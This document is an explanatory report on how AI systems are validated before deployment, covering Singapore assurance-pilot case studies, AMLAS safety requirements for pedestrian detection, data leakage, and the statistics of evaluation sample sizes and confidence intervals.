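# Validating AI systems before deployment: the methods of design, testing and assurance services, and what their evidence shows

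## What a validation service does

AI validation services help an organisation find out whether a machine-learning system is fit for a particular job before deploying it. Some providers send a team of testers, some sell testing software, and many do both. Their clients include hospitals, banks and airlines, as well as the companies that sell AI products to them. The trade is young, but the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the number of companies in the British market at more than 524.

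### Verification, validation and assurance

A machine-learning system has at least one learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A payroll program contains a line of code for overtime, but a model that processes medical reports contains a very large set of numbers instead of a line of code for polyps. A training algorithm adjusted those numbers until the model's outputs fitted the examples.

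Validation means checking that a system does what its users and surroundings need, which includes checking that its written requirements were right. Verification checks only that the system meets those requirements. The distinction comes from ISO 9000, the international standard on quality management, and NIST, the US standards agency, applies it to AI in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025). NIST adds that validation requires knowledge of the user and the context. A supplier can verify a product against a client's specification without meeting its users.

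Changi General Hospital in Singapore built a tool that summarises colonoscopy and tissue reports and recommends follow-up for each patient. It uses a large language model, a model that learns from text and produces text. If the written requirement were a minimum score on a standard measure of summary quality, the tool could meet it and still be one the doctor could not rely on. Such a measure may give every fact in the source equal weight, so a summary could pass while leaving out the number of polyps, which the doctor needs to plan the next examination. The example comes from AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), which describes a trial where 16 testing firms examined 17 working applications, including this one. The foundation belongs to Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency.

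Assurance means producing and communicating evidence that a system is fit for a stated use, for people who must rely on it. Testing is narrower. NIST treats it as one of several evaluation methods, in which a measurement follows a specified, repeatable procedure. User interviews can also contribute to an evaluation, but they are not tests in this sense. The definitions are still unsettled. When NIST published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for designing assessments, its request for comments began with the definitions of testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

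### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

Testers of ordinary software run the program on a fixed input and compare the output with the right answer. This works if the program behaves the same way every time and somebody knows the right answer. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that machine learning violates both assumptions.

Testers of ordinary software can also read the code. SoftServe, the consultancy that tested the Changi tool, wrote the medical guideline on follow-up as rules in Python. Its team noticed that the rules lacked a few unusual cases, a gap that can be fixed by writing the missing rules. The language model that extracts facts from the reports has no such rules to read or amend. Engineers usually split a complicated program into units and test each one, but NIST warns that this is hard with AI. Models behave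 unpredictably, so it is difficult to reason about their effect on the parts around them, and the training data may be unavailable or too extensive to review.

Correct outputs are often undefined as well. This is a particular problem for agents, which carry out a task in several steps using other software. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), an agent may give a different acceptable answer to the same query on each run, and what counts as acceptable may depend on whether the reader is a product manager or a technical lead. A test has to allow that variation and still catch real failures.

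Then there is the dependence on data. For Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, a system's behaviour is a function of its code, data, feature definitions, trained model, prompts and computing environment taken together. Alenezi accordingly replaces the yes-or-no requirement with an "acceptance region": a set of measures, each with a threshold, which the tester computes on a chosen evaluation dataset. The system is acceptable if it meets every threshold. Since the tester works from a finite sample, a pass is a statistical judgement, and Alenezi calls the procedure sound at level δ if

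Pr(procedure accepts the system | system lies outside the acceptance region) ≤ δ.

With δ = 0.05, a system that misses a threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing. This bound covers only sampling error. A sound procedure can still pass a dangerous system if the evaluation dataset lacks the cases that matter. A system can also stop meeting the thresholds without being changed, because the data it receives in use can drift away from the test data.

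Finally, even a small retraining can change any of a model's outputs. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly and its updated version answers 920, the update may have gained 47 correct answers and lost 27. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls the lost answers negative flips and measures them as a share of what the old model got right, here 27 out of 900, or 3%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes the same problem in image classifiers, where slight shifts in a model's decision boundaries can turn even confident, correct predictions into errors. Models with similar scores can also differ in how they reach their answers. Researchers call the existence of many near-optimal models for one task the "Rashomon effect", and *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine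 Learning* (2026) reports that models with similar performance may rely on different features of the input. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested, and a careful client pays for the tests again after an update.

### The steps of an engagement

Two engagements in Singapore show the usual order of work. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes SoftServe's test of the hospital tool. In *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*, the testing firm Resaro describes its test of a search assistant on Singapore Airlines' public website.

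The parties first define the scope and intended use. The airline's assistant answers travellers' questions using retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches the airline's documents and passes what it finds to a language model that writes the reply. Resaro tested the whole application, including the search, not just the language model.

The next step is to choose which risks to test. The airline exercise started with five: inaccurate answers, toxic output, biased output, leaks of private data, and vulnerability to users who try to trick the system. The team weighed the severity and likelihood of each, considered the airline's existing safeguards, and chose to test only for inaccurate or incomplete answers. That was a reasonable use of a limited budget, but the exercise produced no outside evidence on the other four risks.

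The tester then needs metrics. Resaro used a language model to split each answer, and each reference answer, into separate claims, and a model judge (a language model that scores another system's outputs) to compare them. Precision is the share of claims in the answer that the reference supports. Recall is the share of claims in the reference that the answer contains. The F1 score combines them:

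F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the reference states that travellers need a visa and a passport valid for six months, and the assistant mentions only the visa, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. The formula treats both claims as equally important, the same weakness that allowed the polyp count to be left out in the hospital example. Resaro lists weighting claims by importance as a future improvement.

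A score can lead to a decision only after the client sets a pass mark. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) rejects a universal pass mark because a medical diagnosis tool needs more accuracy than a general enquiry service. IMDA puts this step before the tests, which is sensible because a client who has already seen the score will be tempted to set the mark just below it.

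Much of the effort goes into test data. In the Singapore trial, 13 of the 17 projects reported difficulty finding or generating suitable data. The hospital supplied about 100 anonymised reports with answers from medical experts. The airline supplied the questions from its internal tests, and Resaro expanded them to 2,800. About two-thirds of these were entirely synthetic, and the rest were the airline's own questions altered with misspellings and synonyms.

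The number of test cases needed depends on how rare a failure the client needs to catch. To have 99.99% confidence of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, a tester needs about 92,000 independent prompts. Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI, writing in the AI Verify Foundation report, puts the number at roughly 10,000, and IMDA repeats the figure, but 10,000 prompts give only about a 63% chance of seeing at least one such failure. Most testers in the trial used a few hundred.

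The test runs can be quick. SoftServe ran Python scripts in a secure copy of the hospital's system and compared the results with the experts' answers, separately for eight key facts and for the final recommendation. Sometimes the recommendation was right although the facts behind it were wrong, because several criteria can lead to the same advice. Testing only the recommendation would have counted those cases as successes. The whole exercise took the two teams about 30 hours, while many other projects in the trial took 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks.

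The tester reports the scores and, if the testing was detailed enough, where the errors arise. Resaro's extra metrics show whether an assistant retrieved the wrong documents or retrieved the right ones and then invented something. The client makes the repairs, and the tester runs the tests again. Resaro advises repeating them after any material change, and periodically even without one, in case users' questions have changed. Outsiders seldom learn how a system did. The hospital's results are confidential, and Resaro published its method without the airline's scores.

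### What the client hands over and what it receives

The UK government lists what a tester may need from a client:

- requirements that set the boundaries of the system's functions and use;
- inputs, such as training data, and outputs;
- the algorithm behind the model, and the model's parameters;
- arrangements for monitoring, updating and repairing the system;
- documents on management and governance.

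Few engagements require all of this work. Testers' access ranges from a system's full inner workings to its documentation alone, and clients often restrict it for fear of exposing trade secrets. The level of access limits what testers can conclude. A tester who receives only a file of the model's past predictions can recompute its accuracy but cannot try a new input.

The client may receive anything from a letter to a software kit. The security firm Trail of Bits, on its *AI/ML Security* page, offers a written report with the severity of each finding, runnable demonstrations that let engineers reproduce each problem, test programs that the client keeps, and a retest of the fixes. Such results may later be used in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a given use.

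### Who provides the services

Some companies sell testing software that a client's own engineers can run. Advai, a British firm, offers a workbench for attacking and monitoring models and a dashboard for managers who do not read code. It also does the testing itself, as specialist testers such as Resaro do, and recommends on its web page that clients bring it in as soon as they decide to invest in AI.

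Security firms look for ways an attacker could misuse, steal from or break a system. Formal-methods firms prove mathematically that software has a given property. One of them, Galois, advertises in *AI/ML Model Auditing and Assurance* that it eliminates "broad classes of errors" and provides logical guardrails that keep a model within acceptable bounds. Buyers should ask which part of the system such a proof covers, because NIST considers formal verification of large models generally unachievable.

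Certification bodies check a client's claims and attest to the result. The British Standards Institution (BSI), for example, sells an algorithm auditing and dataset testing service. Roberts (2025) presented it to manufacturers in *AI Algorithmic Auditing and Dataset Testing (AA&DT) for the Medical Imaging Industry*. The client uploads its metrics, its dataset and either its model or only the model's predictions. BSI examines data quality, performance, robustness and bias, and gives successful clients a letter affirming their claimed performance figures. In the vocabulary above, this is mostly verification, because the letter confirms the figures for that dataset. A hospital still has to check whether the patients in the dataset resemble its own. AI Magazine (2024) reported that BSI had teamed up with Citadel AI, a maker of auditing software.

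Accountancy firms already have relationships with large, regulated clients. In the Singapore trial, PwC tested an email generator for Standard Chartered's wealth managers and an internal chatbot at UOB, another bank. Some universities also do commissioned work. The University of Melbourne, for example, offers to test clients' models for privacy and resistance to attack.

Whoever does the work, the evidence comes in a handful of kinds, and each answers a different question.

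| Kind of evidence | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Requirements and data records | What should the system do, under what conditions, and do the data cover those conditions? |
| Measurements on held-out data (examples kept out of training) | How often is the system right on cases it has not seen? |
| Tests on altered inputs | Does it stay right when inputs are noisy, unusual or hostile? |
| Mathematical proofs | Does a stated property hold for every input within a defined range? |
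| Simulation | How does the system behave in situations too rare or dangerous to stage? |
| Trials of language-model applications and agents | Does the whole application give acceptable answers and take acceptable actions? |
| Records from use | Does the system perform in service as the tests predicted? |

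## Requirements and data: the design work that testing depends on

A test result showing that a model detects 93% of pedestrians is of little use to a buyer until someone has specified where the car will drive, which mistakes could kill, how many of those mistakes are tolerable and which images the tester should use. An error in any of these specifications carries over into the test result.

The University of York has published a method for producing them, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

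1. Scoping: safety engineers decide which of the whole system's safety requirements fall to the learned component.
2. Requirements: they turn those into measurable requirements on the model.
3. Data: the team specifies and collects the data, and splits them into sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. Learning: developers train several candidate models and use the internal test data to choose one.
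5. Verification: people independent of the developers test the chosen model on data the developers have never seen, or prove properties of it mathematically.
6. Deployment: engineers install the model and test the complete system.

A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. Each stage ends with a written argument that goes into the safety case. The method mainly addresses models that learn once from labelled examples, so it suits a pedestrian detector better than a chatbot.

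*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) works through the example of a self-driving car that must stop for people at a pedestrian crossing. AMLAS later borrowed this example. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies all six AMLAS stages to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. This required 34 documents, even though SMIRK's simulated roads have no other traffic.

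### Operating conditions and hazards

The crossing example defines its operating conditions briefly: the car drives itself in UK towns, in daylight and variable weather, and pedestrians cross the road only at the crossing. SMIRK's conditions are much narrower: a single-lane country road, clear weather with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

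Specifying narrower operating conditions reduces the testing a system needs, but something has to keep the system within those conditions. If the specification excludes darkness, nobody has to test the detector at night, though the car must recognise when it is getting dark. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the car monitor the light level and hand control back to the driver when the light falls below a stated limit.

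Hazard analysis starts from what the system is supposed to do and works out how a failure could hurt someone. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) did this for SimLingo, an experimental driving system that also takes instructions in ordinary language. They listed five functions, such as reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving situations, such as changing lanes and reversing. They then considered what would happen in each situation if a function failed, and rated the severity of the outcome, its likelihood and how far anyone could control it. They set a safety goal for each top-priority hazard. Hazards also depend on the surroundings. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe an inspection drone for underground mines whose hazards include fire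 and explosion.

SMIRK's developers identified two hazards in a workshop. The system might miss a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake when no pedestrian is there. The team rated this "ghost braking" as less severe but much harder to control, because the driver cannot counteract it. Both hazards need a requirement. Gauerhof and colleagues mention unnecessary stops but leave them out of their example, so a car that stopped at every crossing would satisfy their rule.

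### From a hazard to a number

The rule for the whole car does not mention machine learning. The engineers use it to derive requirements for the detector, the component that finds people in the camera images.

| What the requirement covers | Requirement in the crossing example |
|---|---|
| The car | Stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing |
| Distance | At 50 m, identify anyone on the crossing or within a metre of it |
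| Missed detections | Miss no pedestrian in more than one frame in five |
| Position | Place each pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position |
| Robustness | Do all this throughout the operating conditions, and despite specified component failures |

The 50 metres comes from the braking distance. Gauerhof and colleagues assume a car travelling at 60 km/h that loses 20 km/h every second, and conclude that it needs around 50 metres to stop. In fact 50 metres is how far the car would travel in those three seconds without braking. The stopping distance is

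d = v² / (2a) = 16.7² / (2 × 5.6) ≈ 25 m,

where v is the speed in metres per second and a the deceleration in metres per second squared. The mistake is on the safe side, and leaves the car an extra second and a half to react. On the other hand, 5.6 m/s² is firm braking, and the authors wanted a comfortable stop. At a gentler 3 m/s² the car would need about 46 metres. So the requirement may be roughly right, but the stated reasoning does not support it.

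The other figures rest more on judgement. The authors allow one missed frame in five because the next component in the car ignores single-frame changes, and consider 50 cm a sufficient safety margin. The example in AMLAS adds a detection accuracy requirement of 93%, which Borg and colleagues adopted for SMIRK at distances up to 80 metres after a feasibility analysis and simulator tests. They also capped missed pedestrians at 7% within 50 metres. Their checks show that a model can reach 93% but don't establish whether that is safe on a real road. Hawkins and colleagues recommend basing such limits on the performance of an existing system, on published standards or on the views of people who know the setting.

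Numerical requirements must also be consistent with each other. SMIRK's requirements allow it to miss a pedestrian in two or more frames of a five-frame sequence in at most 1% of sequences. Suppose a model misses 7% of pedestrians in each frame, independently of the other frames. It would then miss two or more times in about 4% of sequences, which is over the limit. To meet the limit, its per-frame miss rate would have to drop to about 3.3%. A tester can find such conflicts with a few lines of arithmetic before anyone trains a model.

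Reviewers can find missing requirements too. When SMIRK's partner organisations formally inspected the specification, they added a requirement that the detector recognise pedestrians of any size and appearance.

### From requirements to data

The training images largely determine what a model learns, so the requirements on the model lead to requirements on the data. AMLAS groups these under four headings, which in the crossing example mean the following:

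- **Relevance:** the images show UK crossings and the kinds of people who use them, from the position of the car's own camera.
- **Completeness:** they cover the full range of weather, light, distances and pedestrians, including people who are partly hidden, and the effects of faults such as a scratched lens.
- **Accuracy:** every pedestrian has a label and a box that encloses the whole body and is at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension.
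- **Balance:** no relevant group or condition is under-represented.

The rule about boxes follows from the 50 cm limit. Testers measure position error against the box, so if a labeller leaves an arm outside it, a model could pass even though its true error is more than 50 cm.

Gauerhof and colleagues checked JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe, against their list. The camera's resolution and position were acceptable. But the videos contained no UK crossings, no fog, nobody running and no people with disabilities, and there was no record of how anyone had checked the boxes. Most of the pedestrians were also far closer than 50 metres. A detector trained on these videos did worst on the smallest figures, which are generally the most distant. Averaged over a range of false-alarm rates, it missed about 47% of unobstructed pedestrians between 50 and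 75 pixels tall and about 8% of those between 100 and 200 pixels. This suggests that the detector was weakest at the distance where the car has to decide, although it is not the same measure as one frame in five.

### Checking the data

Labels need checking because the tester treats them as the truth. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal scans in which a model's errors fell by 30% when the same three specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. A tester who accepts the majority-vote labels could count the specialists' mistakes as the model's errors.

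Conditions missing from the data are harder to spot. *PCICF* (2025) gives an example from ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, in which a detector ignores a skateboarder who is moving faster than the pedestrians in its training data. One remedy is to list the conditions that matter and count the examples of each combination. For 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations. Few real datasets will include them all, so AMLAS requires the team to identify the gaps and justify them. Simple totals can also reveal an imbalance. Hawkins and colleagues mention a kidney-failure model from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men, although doctors would use it for women too.

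Then there is leakage, a flaw in the collection, splitting or preparation of data that makes a model look better in the test than it will be in use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, distinguish eight types. Four come from failing to keep training and test data apart:

- using no separate test set;
- preparing both sets together, for example when filling in missing values;
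- using the test data to choose the model's input features;
- leaving duplicates that end up in both sets.

A fifth type is an input that reveals the answer, such as a prescription for blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure. In the remaining three, the test set does not match the claim. It may contain data from before the training period, it may contain cases related to training cases (such as other scans of the same patients), or it may be a biased selection that leaves out difficult cases.

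Their survey found leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. An earlier version, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gave 329. The authors call their result a lower bound, since most of the reviews they drew on examined only the papers' text, not their code. They also reanalysed studies that predicted civil wars. Once they corrected the leakage, complex models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method.

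*Bridging Discovery and Treatment*, a 2025 review of cancer biomarkers, still describes leakage as a recurring problem, though it adds that most demonstrations come from research on methods and few from trials that follow new patients. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that companies can often detect leakage by first deploying a model on a small scale. This approach is reasonable for a product recommender, but a carmaker needs to detect leakage before the car encounters real pedestrians.

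Leakage happens easily with video because neighbouring frames are almost identical. The camera in the crossing example takes 30 frames a second, so assigning frames to the training and test sets at random would put near-copies of training images in the test set. Splitting by whole video is better, but the JAAD images that Gauerhof and colleagues used come from only five locations, and mostly from one, so the same street could still appear in both sets. Borg and colleagues avoided this kind of overlap by using different simulated people in each of SMIRK's three datasets. The only child is in the verification data, which makes the test demanding but also means the model was trained without any images of children.

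### The specification problem

This work still leaves the word "pedestrian" undefined. A complete requirement would have to determine whether every possible image shows a pedestrian, including images of a person in a wheelchair, a child in a cardboard costume or a reflection in a shop window. A rule that precise would itself be a pedestrian detector, and developers use machine learning for this task because they cannot write such a rule. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend and the requirements they can state, and consider even a credible set of requirements very hard to formalise. The same gap limits mathematical proof, which needs a formal statement to prove.

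A good summary is also hard to specify. The testers of the Changi hospital tool could check eight key facts, but they could not list every way a summary might mislead a doctor, for example by putting the one urgent finding at the end of a long paragraph.

The usual argument for partial requirements is that a tester can reject a bad detector without defining what counts as a pedestrian. The JAAD exercise supports this, because a short list of requirements was enough to show that the dataset was inadequate and identify what was missing.

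Pass marks set by experts can also separate good systems from bad ones. Streetsblog's *Four Things to Know About the Historic Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2024) cites tests by an American insurers' institute in which only 11% of pedestrian braking systems on 2023 models avoided the dummy in every condition. The tests did not need a complete definition of a pedestrian. But experts make mistakes. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) reports that the US regulator corrected an error in its test for a pedestrian who crosses from behind an obstruction.

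The reply is weaker when the requirements leave out a situation that occurs in practice. SMIRK's requirements cover only upright people, so the system could meet them all and the car could still run over someone who has fallen in the road. The crossing example is weak because it assumes that people cross only at the crossing.

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. Uber's written operating conditions for the car covered routes, speed and weather, and allowed driving at night. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the design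 more precisely. The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and whenever an object's classification changed, it stopped using the record of that object's earlier movement.

The car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It was travelling at about 44 mph, so it was about 110 metres away, more than twice the distance in the crossing example. The system would have met a requirement to detect an object at 50 metres, and a requirement about people at crossings would not have applied. The investigators found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. They listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

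Partial requirements are therefore better grounds for rejecting a system than for accepting one. Before accepting a system, a client also has to examine the assumptions behind the requirements and what happens when each one fails. A car can measure the light and hand over control at dusk, but it cannot ensure that people use the crossing. For a car on a public road, the developers would have to drop the assumption that they do, extend the requirement to people anywhere on the road, and collect new data to match.

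## Measuring performance on held-out data

Once the requirements and data are ready, a tester can run the model on held-out examples, compare each output with the label and count the correct ones. If 950 of 1,000 outputs are correct, the accuracy is 95%. This figure is evidence of the model's average performance on future cases if they come from the same source as the test cases. The client still has to find out which cases the model gets wrong and how serious those errors are.

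### Which errors to count

Accuracy treats every error alike. Suppose two models screen the same 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a disease.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients missed | 10 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 20 of 950 | 60 of 950 |
| Accuracy | 97.0% | 93.8% |
| Sensitivity (share of sick patients found) | 80% | 96% |
| Precision (share of flagged patients who are sick) | 67% | 44% |

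Model A is more accurate than Model B, but so is a program that calls everybody healthy, which would be right 95% of the time. Model B finds eight more sick patients than Model A and raises 40 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if missing one patient is worse than raising five false alarms. The client has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed patient, because a tester cannot work that out from the data.

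Precision also depends on how common the disease is. If half the patients in the test set were sick, Model B would have 94% precision without behaving any differently. A clinic that bought the model because of that figure, but whose patients rarely had the disease, would find that most of the patients it flagged were healthy.

Many models also give a probability with each answer. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens: of the patients to whom it assigns an 80% risk, about 80% turn out to be sick. Testers check this by sorting the predictions into bands and comparing the average prediction in each band with the actual outcome. A common summary is the expected calibration error,

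ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |actual share in band b − average prediction in band b|,

where n_b is the number of cases in the band and N the total. If the predictions in one band average 90%, and 160 of its 200 patients are sick, the gap for that band is 10 percentage points.

Calibration matters when the client acts on the probabilities. If missing a sick patient is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to flag everyone whose risk exceeds 1/(1 + 20), or about 5%. A badly calibrated model might assign 2% to patients whose real risk is 10%, and the clinic would send them home. But calibration is not enough by itself. If 5% of the 1,000 patients were ill, a model that gave every patient a 5% risk would be perfectly calibrated, but the clinic couldn't use it to decide which patients to flag.

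### How precise the score is

A different 1,000 patients would produce a slightly different score. Testers express this uncertainty as a confidence interval. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. For an accuracy s measured on n independent cases, the standard error is

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n),

and the usual 95% interval is s ± 1.96 × SE. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error beside every score. This shortcut needs a large sample, however, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. For a model that gets 50 out of 50 right, the shortcut gives 100% plus or minus nothing. The Wilson interval handles small samples better:

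[s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 93.5% to 96.2% for 950 correct out of 1,000, and from about 79% to 96% for a subgroup with 45 correct out of 50. If the requirement is 93%, as in the pedestrian example, the overall score passes because its whole interval lies above 93%. The subgroup's score of 90% is below the requirement, but its true rate could plausibly be above or below 93%.

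Subgroup scores are necessary because a high average can hide poor performance on a subgroup. In a test of 1,000 cases, a model could get 25 of the 50 cases in one subgroup wrong and still score 95% overall by answering 925 of the other 950 correctly. But scores for small subgroups are imprecise. Measuring an accuracy of around 90% to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 cases per subgroup. Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. Among 95% confidence intervals for 20 subgroups, about one will miss the true accuracy by chance, so it makes sense to collect more data from a subgroup with a bad score before drawing conclusions.

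Comparisons between groups are even less precise. AI Verify Foundation records that the Singapore trial measured a tool for screening job candidates by its impact ratio by sex and race, which is one group's selection rate divided by another's. If such a tool recommended 15 of 50 women and 20 of 50 men, the ratio would be 0.75. The 95% interval would run from about 0.44 to 1.3, which is consistent with either serious discrimination against women or none.

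Testers can sometimes measure an improvement more precisely without adding questions. The update described earlier raised a model's score from 900 to 920 out of 1,000 by gaining 47 correct answers and losing 27. If the tester treats the two scores as separate experiments, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from −0.5 to 4.5 percentage points, so the update may not have helped. But both versions answered the same questions, and Miller advises analysing the difference question by question in such cases. Because only 74 results changed, this narrows the interval to between 0.3 and 3.7 points, so the improvement is probably real.

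The right interval also depends on what the client wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for chance in the choice of questions. Two models may therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when there is only weak evidence that they differ in generalized accuracy. Buyers usually need generalized accuracy because their customers will ask different questions from those in the test. NIST also recommends a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question, which narrows the intervals but requires extra assumptions. In a separate draft, NIST asks testers to report confidence intervals or standard errors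 with their benchmark scores, according to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*.

### How many clean tests rule out a rare failure

For a dangerous failure, the client may want evidence that it almost never happens. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of cases. It passes any one test case with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants a model this bad to have at most a small chance, α, of passing every case. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = α and taking logarithms gives

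n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p).

If the model passes n cases without a failure, the tester can say with confidence 1 − α that its failure rate is below p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Confidence | Failure-free cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 29,956 |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 92,099 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below p takes about 3/p independent test cases with no errors. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites versions of it from 1934 and 1983.

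In the Singapore report, Safeer Mohiuddin estimated that the case in the last row would take about 10,000 prompts. That figure is 1/p, the average number of prompts per failure. Because failures do not occur at regular intervals, the probability that 10,000 prompts contain none is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, which gives the 63% stated earlier. Running 10,000 prompts without a failure rules out a failure rate of 0.03% with 95% confidence, or about 0.09% with the 99.99% confidence that Mohiuddin specified. Mohiuddin used his figure to argue that brute-force testing is impractical, and the correct number strengthens that argument. The few hundred cases that most testers in the trial used can rule out a failure rate of about 1%.

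The formula applies only when no case fails. If the tester decides in advance to tolerate one failure, ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 473 cases instead of 299. If the developers fix the failure, the tester needs new cases, because the fix may work only for the case that failed.

Whether a failure rate is tolerable depends partly on how heavily people will use the system. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the estimated rate by the expected number of queries. At a million queries a month, a 0.01% rate means about 100 failures. That may be tolerable if a shop's chatbot is giving the wrong opening hours, but not if a medical chatbot is giving the wrong dose.

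Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines how much a clean result, one with no harmful answers, should change estimates of a system's true rate of harmful answers. Suppose that rate is either 1% or 0.5%, and both seem equally likely before testing. After 458 clean prompts, the higher rate is one-tenth as likely as the lower one. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for this test. But if the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean prompts reduce the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones, for which developers will need other kinds of evidence.

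Testers may be able to estimate the probability of a rare failure without waiting for it to happen. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that breaks the event into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. If each of three steps happens one time in 100, the event has a probability of one in a million, and a tester can measure each step with a modest sample. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the choice of steps.

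### What breaks the arithmetic

All these calculations assume that the test cases are independent and resemble a random draw from the cases the system will handle in use. Real test sets often violate both assumptions.

Many test sets contain groups of related questions. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong at once. Miller corrects for this by adding a term for each pair of questions in the same group:

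SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from one group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If a model tends to get related questions right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. When Miller applied the correction to results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The 9,622 questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which consists of 250 maths problems in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

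The same problem affects the misspelled copies of airline questions in the Singapore trial and the neighbouring video frames in the pedestrian example. It matters even more for the failure-free formula. A tester who rewords ten questions 30 times each has 300 prompts, but may have little more evidence than from ten prompts.

Contamination, the leakage of test items into the training data, is hard to avoid with language models because they are trained on huge collections of web text, which may include published tests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. Models' scores drop significantly on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because some of the originals were in the models' training data. The obvious remedy is to keep the test secret. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation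 Program*, NIST started a programme in July 2026 that tests models on datasets their developers cannot see.

Developers can also overfit to a secret test if they keep using its scores to make choices. Suppose they test 20 models, each with a true accuracy of 95%, on the same 1,000 cases. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will score about 96.3% on average, through luck alone. AMLAS guards against this by reserving the verification data for people outside the development team. A client should ask how many times the developers have already used the test set.

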